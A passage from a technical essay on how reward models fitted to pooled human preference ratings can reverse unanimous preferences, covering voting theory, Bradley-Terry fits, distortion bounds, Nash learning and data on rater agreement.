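However, majority voting can't overrule a unanimous group when an odd number of people with separable preferences vote on just two yes-or-no proposals, as Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) show in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*. More than half the voters are on the winning side of each proposal, so at least one voter is on the winning side of both. That voter gets their favourite outcome, so the group can't unanimously prefer a different one. With three proposals, the three majorities may have no voter in common. Majority voting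 also can't overrule a unanimous group on any number of proposals if voters judge each outcome only by how many decisions go their way.

These theorems show that a bad outcome is possible but not that it is common. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver leave open how often it happens as the number of proposals grows. Asking voters to rank whole combinations would provide the missing information, but 17 yes-or-no proposals already have 131,072 combinations.

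Another remedy is to vote on the issues one after another and announce each result before the next vote. If the users have already switched on web search and worked examples, all three will vote against quotations, because they know that a third feature would give them their worst combination. Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence prevents a group from choosing an outcome that everyone ranks last.

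The protection is limited, because only the last vote takes place with everything else settled. Xia, Lang and Ying give an example with three issues in which voting in sequence still leads to a combination that everyone ranks below four of the other seven. Voters who know one another's preferences and plan ahead can do even worse. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) prove in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* that with ten issues and at least 201 voters, some sets of preferences produce a winner that everyone ranks below 969 of the 1,024 combinations. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show that sequential voting usually works badly.

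### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Suppose two neighbours, Carla and Dev, can ask for a final decision on a proposed road. Carla wants the road and is 90% sure the council will approve it. Dev opposes the road and is 90% sure the council will reject it. Asking for a decision reduces each neighbour's payoff by 0.1, and leaving the matter open gives each a payoff of 0.

| | Chance of approval | Value if approved | Value if rejected | Expected value after the cost |
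|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.7 |
| Dev | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 + 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.7 |
| Average person | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

Both neighbours want a decision, but an imaginary person with their average belief and average values opposes it. That person doesn't care whether the council approves the road, and so sees only the cost.

Averaging Carla's and Dev's expected values would have given +0.7 and kept their agreement. But an observer with a single set of beliefs and a single set of values generally can't do this. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) describes his earlier proof that, when people's beliefs and values differ in the relevant ways, an observer who ranks choices by expected utility and follows every unanimous strict preference must copy one person's beliefs or one person's values. No such observer exists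 if they must also be indifferent whenever everyone else is and side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes. Harsanyi avoided this problem by assuming that everyone agrees on probabilities.

### Is it a mistake to overrule Carla and Dev?

Mongin argues that an observer has no duty to follow a group whose members agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life. The others expect that way of life to survive and want a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation willing to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat the unanimous vote as a reason to build it, because nobody can accept both groups' reasons at once.

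Mongin's argument excuses the average person for ignoring the vote, but it doesn't show that they are right to oppose the bridge. Mongin says that the observer has no answer until they decide whose reasons to accept, while the average person gives a definite answer.

Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gets a utility of 1 from winning, −5 from losing and 0 from calling it off. Each should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, so they agree to fight only because both are confident. If each is 90% sure he will win, their average belief is that each has an even chance, and their average utility is −2 whoever wins. The average person would therefore call off the duel.

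Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should have to follow a unanimous view only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Like Harsanyi, they state this condition for indifference. They prove that it holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. The result for probabilities is surprising because the condition ignores every choice on which people's beliefs conflict. The proof starts with events on which they agree. If everyone gives an event a 50% chance, everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. The proof extends this reasoning to all other events. On this view, it is right to average beliefs and values separately, even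 when doing so overrules Carla and Dev.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people's tastes can't be wrong, but that if two people's beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They would accept a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. Carla wants a decision only if the chance of approval is above 55%, and Dev wants one only if it is below 45%. No single belief satisfies both, so their agreement fails the test.

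The outcomes support this view. If the council approves the road, Carla gains 0.9 and Dev loses 1.1. If it rejects the road, Dev gains 0.9 and Carla loses 1.1. Either way, they lose 0.2 in total, so they have in effect made a bet and paid a fee for it. Their average result is −0.1, the same as the average person's. That figure would be the same if the average person used any other probability, because the neighbours' average values are zero in both cases. A system that combined its own forecast with users' average values would therefore reach the same verdict.

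The coin toss between short and long answers also leaves one user satisfied and the other disappointed, but the disappointed user is no worse off than under the average setting. Both users also have the same correct belief about the coin. Their agreement therefore passes the test, and overruling them gives up an available improvement.

### Limits of the averaging remedy

Averaging beliefs can still give bad answers when people have different information. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back without showing anyone. They then estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black ball, so each puts the chance of an even total at 10%, and the average is also 10%. But an observer who hears both estimates can work out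 that both people saw a white ball, so the total is certainly even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that the 2004 condition can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their information.

Mongin also thinks unanimity can be spurious when nobody is uncertain about anything. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group likes the first effect and dislikes the second, while the other group has the opposite tastes. Each group gives more weight to the effect it likes, so both support the bridge. Mongin argues that an observer must still decide whether the effects are good or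 bad overall and can't settle this by pointing to the agreement.

This version is a less convincing reason to overrule people. Carla and Dev can't both get what they expect, but both groups here will get the bridge they voted for, with the effects they predicted, and will consider themselves better off. Similarly, the three users who don't want every feature switched on disagree about which two to keep, but they aren't mistaken about what having all three would be like.

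## Theorems about reward models fitted to pooled ratings

Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that best predict raters' choices between pairs of responses, not by averaging people's utilities, settings or beliefs. If they can choose each response's score freely, the best-fitting scores never contradict a preference that all raters share. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has rated, so it computes all its scores from shared features, which makes a unanimity reversal possible.

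### A separate score for every response

If a developer knows how often raters prefer each response to every other, and can give each response any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals, across the whole population of raters.

For example, suppose two thirds of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other third rank them C, B, A. A wins 67% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 33%. With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.47 and A about 0.94. These scores predict that A beats B 61% of the time and C 72% of the time. Both predictions differ slightly from the actual rate of 67%, but their average is 67%, which is A's Borda score.

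Halpern and colleagues prove that this match always occurs. Training minimises a measure of misfit called the loss. If a response's predicted win rate against random rivals differed from its actual win rate, the developer could lower the loss by moving that response's score up or down. At the best fit the two must therefore be equal, so for every response y,

Borda score of y = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

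The right-hand side rises with r(y), and all responses face the same pool of rivals, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo found the equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

If every rater prefers X to Y and ranks responses consistently, X gets a higher Borda score and a higher fitted score than Y. This is because any rater who picks Y over some rival Z would also pick X over Z, so X wins wherever Y wins, and X also beats Y. The same argument works for raters who sometimes waver, provided X has a better chance than Y against every rival. Disagreement among raters therefore cannot produce a unanimity reversal by itself.

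The Borda score also favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and critics have long complained that this rewards blandness.

### Scores computed from shared features

Reward models compute a response's score from its numerical features instead of storing a separate score for each response, so they can score new responses. The simplest kind, a linear reward model, computes a weighted sum of fixed features. A developer can build one by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using the output of the remaining layers as features, and fitting only the weights to the ratings. Many developers also train the features, so the linear model is a simplification.

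Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that linear reward models can reverse a preference shared by every rater. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. It holds even if the developer has every rater's complete ranking and each rater ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features. In that case, the developer could avoid the reversal by copying one rater's weights, but minimising the loss can produce weights that cause it.

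Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. One value in the proof is wrong, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that it can be corrected. The version below shifts the copies a little differently, so that all raters prefer every copy to its original. Two thirds of raters have weights (1, 1), so they value both features equally. The other third have weights (−1, 0), so they want less of the first feature and don't care about the second. Each copy has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Below, e is a tiny positive number.

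| | Features | Utility to the majority | Utility to the minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from original to copy | (−e, +2e) | +e | +e | −0.47e |

The majority gains 2e from the second feature and loses e from the first. The minority gains e because it wants less of the first. Everyone therefore prefers each copy to its original.

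The raters rank A, B and C as in the earlier example, so the best scores for these three are again 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A linear model can produce these scores with weights of 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second, since 2 × 0.47 = 0.94. As e shrinks towards zero, the best weights for all six responses approach (0.47, 0). With these weights, every copy scores lower than its original, because having less of the first feature lowers its score and having more of the second adds nothing.

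The reversal also occurs when e is small but finite. With e = 0.01, the best weights are about (0.43, 0.08), and each copy scores about 0.003 below its original. If e is larger than about 0.023, the unanimous comparisons have enough influence to restore the right order.

The gap between the two nearly identical responses is only 0.003, and each rater gains only 0.01 from the copy, but the same error can be large when a reward model scores responses that weren't in its training data. Suppose a developer fits the model to A, B and C alone, which gives weights of (0.47, 0), and then scores a new response D with features (1, 3). D is worth 4 to the majority, which values A at 3, and −1 to the minority, which values A at −2. Everyone prefers D by a full point, but the model gives D a score of 0.47 and A a score of 0.94, and so predicts that raters would pick A over D 61% of the time.

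### Why the weights come out wrong

A and B differ by one unit of the first feature, and B and C differ by one unit of each feature. Raters split two to one on both pairs, so the fitted reward gap is 0.47 for both. From the gap between A and B, a unit of the first feature is worth 0.47. That accounts for the whole gap between B and C, so the second feature gets a weight of zero.

But the majority values the step from C to B twice as much as the step from B to A. Their choices don't show this, because raters pick B whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. If the developer knew everyone's utilities and averaged them, the weights would be two thirds of (1, 1) plus one third of (−1, 0), which is (1/3, 2/3). This average scores each copy e higher than its original, and any positively weighted sum of the raters' utilities would also score the copy higher. No such sum gives the weights (0.47,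 0), because putting no weight on the second feature would mean ignoring the majority, and the weight on the first feature would then be negative.

The unanimous comparisons can't correct the error when e is small. The six responses make 15 pairs, and raters agree on three of them and disagree on 12. Because each copy is so close to its original, even a large change in the weights barely changes the predictions for the three unanimous pairs, so getting them right hardly lowers the loss. The same weights also determine the predictions for the disputed pairs, which differ by a whole unit or more, so the change would make those predictions noticeably worse.

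The example also depends on raters always choosing the option with higher utility. If each rater instead chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the utilities in the table, the majority would pick B over C more reliably than A over B, which gives some information about how much they value the second feature. The weights fitted to A, B and C would then be about (0.21, 0.42), almost proportional to the average of the raters' weights, and the copies would score higher than the originals. If everyone's utilities were ten times as large, raters would almost always choose the option with higher utility, and the reversal would return.

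### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the Bradley-Terry fit can reverse a unanimous preference even when the reward model can do more than add up weighted features. Their result covers scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, which can include squares, products and higher powers of the features up to some limit.

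Their example again has two types of rater in a ratio of two to one. The majority wants more of the first feature and the minority wants more of the second. Among most of the responses, a gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. A score that falls as either feature rises predicts the majority's choices well among these responses, and Hollender and Kraiczy arrange them so that no other polynomial of the permitted degree fits as well. They then add a response with slightly more of both features than an existing one. Every rater prefers the new response, but it gets a lower score.

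The number of responses in the example grows with the flexibility of the model. The example needs four responses for a linear model, eight for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. A developer could therefore avoid the reversal on a particular dataset by choosing a flexible enough model, but no fixed degree avoids it on every dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

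These theorems show that raters' unanimous preferences can be reversed when responses are carefully placed, but not how often this happens in practice. With many raters, unanimity is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when developers judge responses by a short list of written principles, as Anthropic does in its "constitutional" training method. Each principle then takes the place of a rater. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a reversal means that one response is better than another on all three and still gets a lower score. One response is much more likely to be better on all three principles than to be preferred by every rater in a large group.

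### Disagreement or limited fit

Hollender and Kraiczy also give an example with a single rater, which helps separate two possible causes. In a version with simple numbers, the rater has weights (0.5, 1) and compares three responses.

| | Features | Utility to the rater | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| R | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

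The rater prefers P to R and R to Q. Suppose the developer requires the squares of the model's weights to add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve P, which differs from the other responses almost entirely in the first feature. The weights that minimize the loss are therefore very close to (1, 0), with nearly all the weight on that feature. R then scores below Q, even though the only rater prefers R to Q.

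Without the limit, the reversal would disappear, because the developer could use weights of (50, 100), or any larger multiple of the rater's own weights, and predict all three choices with a confidence that grows with the multiple. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget. Under it, common comparisons and comparisons between responses with very different features influence the fitted weights most.

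So disagreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reversal. One occurs even with the single rater, and none occurs among raters who disagree if every response can have its own score. Both reversals require a model that can't fit every comparison as closely as it would fit that comparison alone. Disagreement still matters because it creates such a limit without any decision by the developer. If a third of raters reject the majority's choice, a very large score gap would give their choices a probability near zero, which the loss penalises heavily. The weights therefore stay small, and the model can't get the minor comparisons right just by increasing them.

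This explanation suggests changing the data instead of the model. We can picture each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss never reverses a unanimous preference if the arrows have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, and at least two raters have different priorities. This also holds for responses outside the training data.

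With such even coverage, each rater's contribution to the loss depends only on the size of the model's weights and the angle between those weights and the rater's own. Suppose the model reverses a preference everyone shares. The developer can then reduce the angle to every rater's weights by turning the model's weights towards the change everyone wants, without altering their size. This lowers every rater's contribution, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

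The data in the six-response example are nothing like this, because the arrows between A, B and C all lie within 45 degrees of one another and no arrow of comparable length points towards the change that everyone prefers. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the arrows are systematically longer in some directions, because longer arrows have more influence. Developers can correct the lengths by rescaling the arrows. Correcting the directions is harder, since it may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones, and the feature sets developers take from language models often have hundreds of dimensions.

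### What pooled choices can't reveal

The problem in the six-response example arose because the choices did not show how strongly the majority felt. A developer who has only pooled win rates faces this problem even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Suppose raters compare X with Y and choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. In one population, everyone prefers X by 0.2 units of utility, so each rater picks X about 55% of the time. In another, three quarters of raters prefer X by 1 and pick it 73% of the time, while the remaining quarter prefer Y by 5 and almost never pick X. The pooled win rate for X is again about 55%. But average utility is higher for X by 0.2 in the first population and higher for Y by 0.5 in the second, so a developer who sees only the pooled win rate can't tell which response gives people more utility on average.

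The two populations look alike because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. As the strength of a preference grows from 3 to 5, the chance of choosing the preferred response rises only from 95% to 99%. Halpern and colleagues explain that average utility would be recoverable if and only if the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with the strength of preference.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility real users can lose when developers train an AI to please the "mythical" user that the reward model represents. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any AI could achieve divided by the average utility the trained AI achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

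In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities after a number s multiplies the gap between their utilities. A larger s means more decisive raters. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

With s = 1, a rater picks the best possible response over the worst possible one 73% of the time, and the formula gives 1.08. With s = 5, the rater picks the best response more than 99% of the time, but the formula gives 2.53, so users may get only about 40% of the achievable average. The worst case is worse with more decisive raters because their choices show less about how strongly they prefer one response to another.

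Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. If training can move the AI any distance from the original model, its worst-case distortion is at least about s for large s, roughly twice the minimum, and at most on the order of s². With the usual limit on this movement, the worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially with s, and it can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison aren't drawn independently. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

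A large distortion does not imply a unanimity reversal, because average utility can be far below its maximum while many people get exactly what they want. The bounds also describe the worst possible population, so a typical group of raters may lose much less.

Developers can recover some of the missing information by collecting more data from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on features, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. The developer must record which comparisons came from the same rater, information that pooling discards. The time a rater takes to decide can also help, since it carries information about the strength of the preference.

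### Majorities that go round in a circle

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the pooled choices. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle even though every rater is consistent.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of two thirds requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B that much more than C, and C that much more than A. This is impossible because the three gaps must sum to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, which makes the raters seem indifferent when all of them have clear preferences. On every pair a third of raters disagree with the rest, so this isn't a unanimity reversal.

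*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how the choice of features affects this problem. It splits the avoidable part of the loss exactly into two components, embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss arises when the features fail to distinguish responses that raters judge differently. Agreement cost arises when the model can distinguish the responses but no single score fits the pooled choices between them.

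In the example of the cycle, suppose the features can't tell A from C. B then wins half its comparisons against the merged pair, because it beats C two thirds of the time and A one third of the time. Equal scores fit these merged data perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole avoidable loss, about 0.057 for each comparison of two different responses, is embedding loss. If the developer adds a feature that separates A from C, the embedding loss disappears, but the scores now have to fit the cycle. The best scores are still equal, so the whole 0.057 is now agreement cost.

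The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, lower bounds on the two components move in opposite directions as features become more detailed. In tests on simulated choices and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. More detailed features won't remove a real conflict between majorities, but these results don't show that adding them makes the best possible fit worse. A model can always ignore an extra feature, so the total should rise only if the developer restricts the scores, has too little data or fits the model imperfectly.

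### What the proposed repairs guarantee

One possible repair is to replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this, treating the minority's votes as noise. Ge and colleagues prove that it makes a linear model follow the majority's ranking whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking that some set of weights can produce. But they also prove that no method of choosing a linear ranking from majority choices alone can always preserve the order of pairs on which all raters agree. If no weights can match every majority choice, the ranking must contradict the majority on at least one pair, and the method has no information to distinguish a pair that divided raters 51 to 49 from a pair on which everyone agreed.

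Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that allows only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The ranking is filled from the top down, and each position goes to the available response that beats the most others by majority vote. The result follows the majority ranking when a linear model can produce it, and puts a response first if most raters rank it first. In the six-response example, the rule would rank every copy above its original. It would also reproduce the majority's ranking, so the minority's preferences would have no effect wherever the two groups disagree.

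The rule works only if at least one set of weights respects all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. That assumption can easily be false. Suppose the only feature is length, and everyone prefers a medium answer to both a short one and a long one. A linear score either rises or falls with length, so it can't put the medium answer first, and the rule returns no ranking.

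*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* handles such cases by adding a separate correction, called slack, to each response's score. The method always finds the smallest total slack that makes the scores agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. This total shows how far the raters' preferences are from anything the features can express. In the example of the three lengths, raising the medium answer's score is enough.

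The guarantee covers only responses that raters have compared. A new response has no slack of its own, so its score comes from the weights alone, which may still reverse unanimous preferences. The paper therefore proposes a second version that also penalises mistakes made by the weights alone. In its experiments, this version made fewer such mistakes than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model, but still made some.

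Changing how much each comparison counts can solve a different problem, which is that language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer, and these can change the Borda scores of other responses. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and ties with C, while B beats C 65% of the time. A's Borda score is 55% and B's is 52.5%. If the developer adds a paraphrase of C that raters treat exactly like C, A's score falls to 53.3% and B's rises to 56.7%, so B overtakes A although nobody's opinion of either has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. It guarantees that adding another near-duplicate hardly changes the scores, as long as raters' choices also change gradually from one response to a similar one. The developer still has to decide what counts as similar, and a linear model can still reverse a unanimous preference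 because the guarantee covers only stability.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a model trained to predict how often raters prefer one response to another. The developer then looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In the example of the cycle, that mixture gives A, B and C a third of the time each. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium because the mixture is the best strategy in a game where two players each offer a response and the raters pick the winner.

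If the predicted win rates are accurate and nothing limits how far training can move the AI, Nash learning respects unanimity, meaning that it never gives response Y if everyone prefers X. If a mixture sometimes included Y, replacing Y with X would produce a mixture that beats it, but Nash learning chooses a mixture that no other can beat. Gölz and colleagues also prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest worst-case distortion possible with one comparison per rater, even when training must keep the AI close to the original model. But it doesn't protect minorities. In the six-response example, Nash learning would always give the copy of A because two thirds of raters prefer it to everything else, even though the minority ranks it fifth.

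An AI that knows something about its users can give different groups different mixtures. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to do this. Their method learns from one comparison per user, and each user may belong to several overlapping groups. With enough data, it achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, comparing each group's result with the best single mixture for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the limit on how far training can move the AI allows that response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

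Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the results. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The improvement depends on choosing groups whose members have similar tastes. They prove that no method can improve on the original worst-case bound if group membership is unrelated to what people want.

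## What data from human raters show

A linear reward model can rank responses against the raters' unanimous preference because it computes every score from shared features. Researchers can measure how often this happens only if several people judge the same responses, but many preference datasets have only one rater per prompt.

### How often a fitted model overrules raters who agree

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* counts reversals in rankings that Google DeepMind collected for a study of whether AI can help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four AI-written statements. The researchers drew 500 votes at a time, covering 2,000 statements. They used a fixed text encoder to turn each statement into a list of 768 numbers, called features, and then fitted one set of weights to all the rankings.

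The linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. It reversed 17.51% of pairs overall, which implies that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. If five people ranked at random, they would all agree on one pair in 16. Each vote has six pairs, so in 500 votes the model reversed roughly 17 of 760 unanimous pairs and about 500 of the other 2,240. Unanimity reversals do occur with real rankings, but at about a tenth the rate of majority reversals.

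Those 17 reversals are also milder than Kirman's, where the representative agent's choice goes against the preference of everyone it represents. The model here represents everyone who took part in the 500 votes, but each reversal goes against only the five participants who ranked the two statements involved. A larger group might have split on the same statements.

The rate also depends on how the researchers fitted the model. To match four statements, a model has to get three score gaps right, so 500 votes require 1,500 gaps, and this model had only 768 weights to produce them. The researchers kept each weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps, which may have caused some of the reversals. However, the rates cover only pairs the model had already seen, and models usually do worse on new ones. Many developers train the encoder along with the weights, so the reward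 models behind commercial assistants could have quite different rates.

In further tests, the researchers compressed the 768 features into fewer. They also tested their own alternative, which corrects individual scores and penalises mistakes made by the weights alone. The table shows the share of pairs that each method's weights reversed when used without the corrections.

| Votes and features | Unanimous pairs: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs: alternative | All pairs: Bradley-Terry | All pairs: alternative |
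|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 votes, 25 features | 14.9% | 13.7% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| 100 votes, 100 features | 5.7% | 5.9% | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| 500 votes, 150 features | 8.3% | 9.3% | 25.7% | 23.5% |
| 500 votes, 500 features | 3.3% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| 500 votes, 768 features | 2.2% | 0.4% | 17.5% | 1.4% |

With 500 votes, increasing the number of features from 150 to 768 cut the Bradley-Terry model's unanimity reversals by almost three quarters. The raters' disagreement was the same in both cases, so most of the reversals at 150 features came from the model's limited ability to fit the rankings.

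With all 768 features, the alternative did far better than the Bradley-Terry model, reversing only 0.44% of unanimous pairs and 1.72% of majority pairs. But with 100 to 500 features, it reversed more unanimous pairs than the Bradley-Terry model did, even though it was designed to respect unanimity and reversed fewer pairs overall. This is probably because the model couldn't fit every pair, and the alternative's penalty is the same for reversing a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 vote, while the Bradley-Terry loss is much higher for a reversed 5–0 vote.

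The researchers also simulated raters to control the amount of disagreement. Eleven simulated raters ranked 50 responses, each with 25 features. Every ranking was a noisy copy of one reference ranking, and the noise ranged from none to so much that all rankings were equally likely. The Bradley-Terry model reversed more pairs than the alternative, and the difference grew with the noise. Unanimity is very rare at high noise levels, so the reversal rate for unanimous pairs there depends on a handful of cases. Eleven raters who rank at random all agree on about one of the 1,225 pairs.

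*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses data on jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations to measure how badly a single score fits pooled choices. These tests don't show how often a model overrules raters who agree, because a model with a separate score for every item can fit pooled choices badly without reversing any unanimous preference. The paper also simulates ten rounds of training, each of which shifts the AI towards high-scoring responses and then refits the reward model. The total loss grew over the rounds.

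### How often raters agree

Older preference datasets can't show whether people agree. Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters but don't record who made which comparison. PRISM, released by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, records the choices of each of its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, so researchers could use it to study how preferences vary from person to person. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which compares datasets, reports that only one person judged each PRISM prompt.

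Zhang and colleagues collected a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can count how often ten people agree.

In other studies, how often two raters agree depends heavily on what they are judging. Raters in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared responses by AI agents that handle private information, and two raters preferred the same response 78.1% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 pairs of AI responses was close to 80%. But in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two raters agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

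Even when any two people usually agree, a large group is rarely unanimous. Suppose that on every pair of responses, 87.4% of people prefer one of the two. Two people picked at random then agree 78% of the time, because 0.874² + 0.126² = 0.78. Five people all agree on 51% of pairs, ten people on 26%, and a hundred people on about one pair in 700,000. If two people agree only 56% of the time, as they did about persuasive arguments, the same calculation shows that five people all agree on 14% of pairs.

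Unanimity is more common than this because real pairs vary. In some pairs, one response is so bad that hardly anyone would choose it, and a hundred people may well agree. But a reward model is presumably least likely to get those pairs wrong. With many raters, unanimity reversals may therefore be rare, since they require the model to fail on a pair that everyone agrees about.

### Do ratings record preferences?

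People also sometimes choose differently when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI should use what it remembers about a user, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called that response only slightly better, and in 74% of the other 46.

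This makes unanimity hard to recognise in the data. Someone who picks their preferred response 80% of the time will give the same answer twice in 68% of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If five such people all prefer X to Y, all five will pick X only 33% of the time, and the rest of the time their shared preference will look like a disagreement. Five people with no preference will also sometimes agree by chance. So the 2.24% in the study of group rankings is a rate for unanimous votes, and the rate for unanimous preferences could be higher or lower. Some of the votes that the model overruled may have come about by chance.

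Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many ratings don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM, where people scored responses on a scale of about 100 points. They found 683 cases in which the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

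In 44 of the 136 cases, the text was exactly the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 showed no real preference, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, they judged that people had made up their minds on the spot and weighed different considerations each time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The scores differed widely in all 44 cases, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general.

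They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. In three pairs, the two requests meant the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

Errors like these matter more when they don't cancel out across raters, and in PluriHarms they didn't. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these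 raters would improve a reward model.

Kirman assumes that people know what they want, as the consumers in his diagram do. If raters have no preference between two responses, a model that ranks them against the raters' votes hasn't made anyone worse off. This objection is weaker when the responses clearly differ in quality, where Ghafouri and colleagues accept that most people probably have stable preferences.

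### Answers that raters never see

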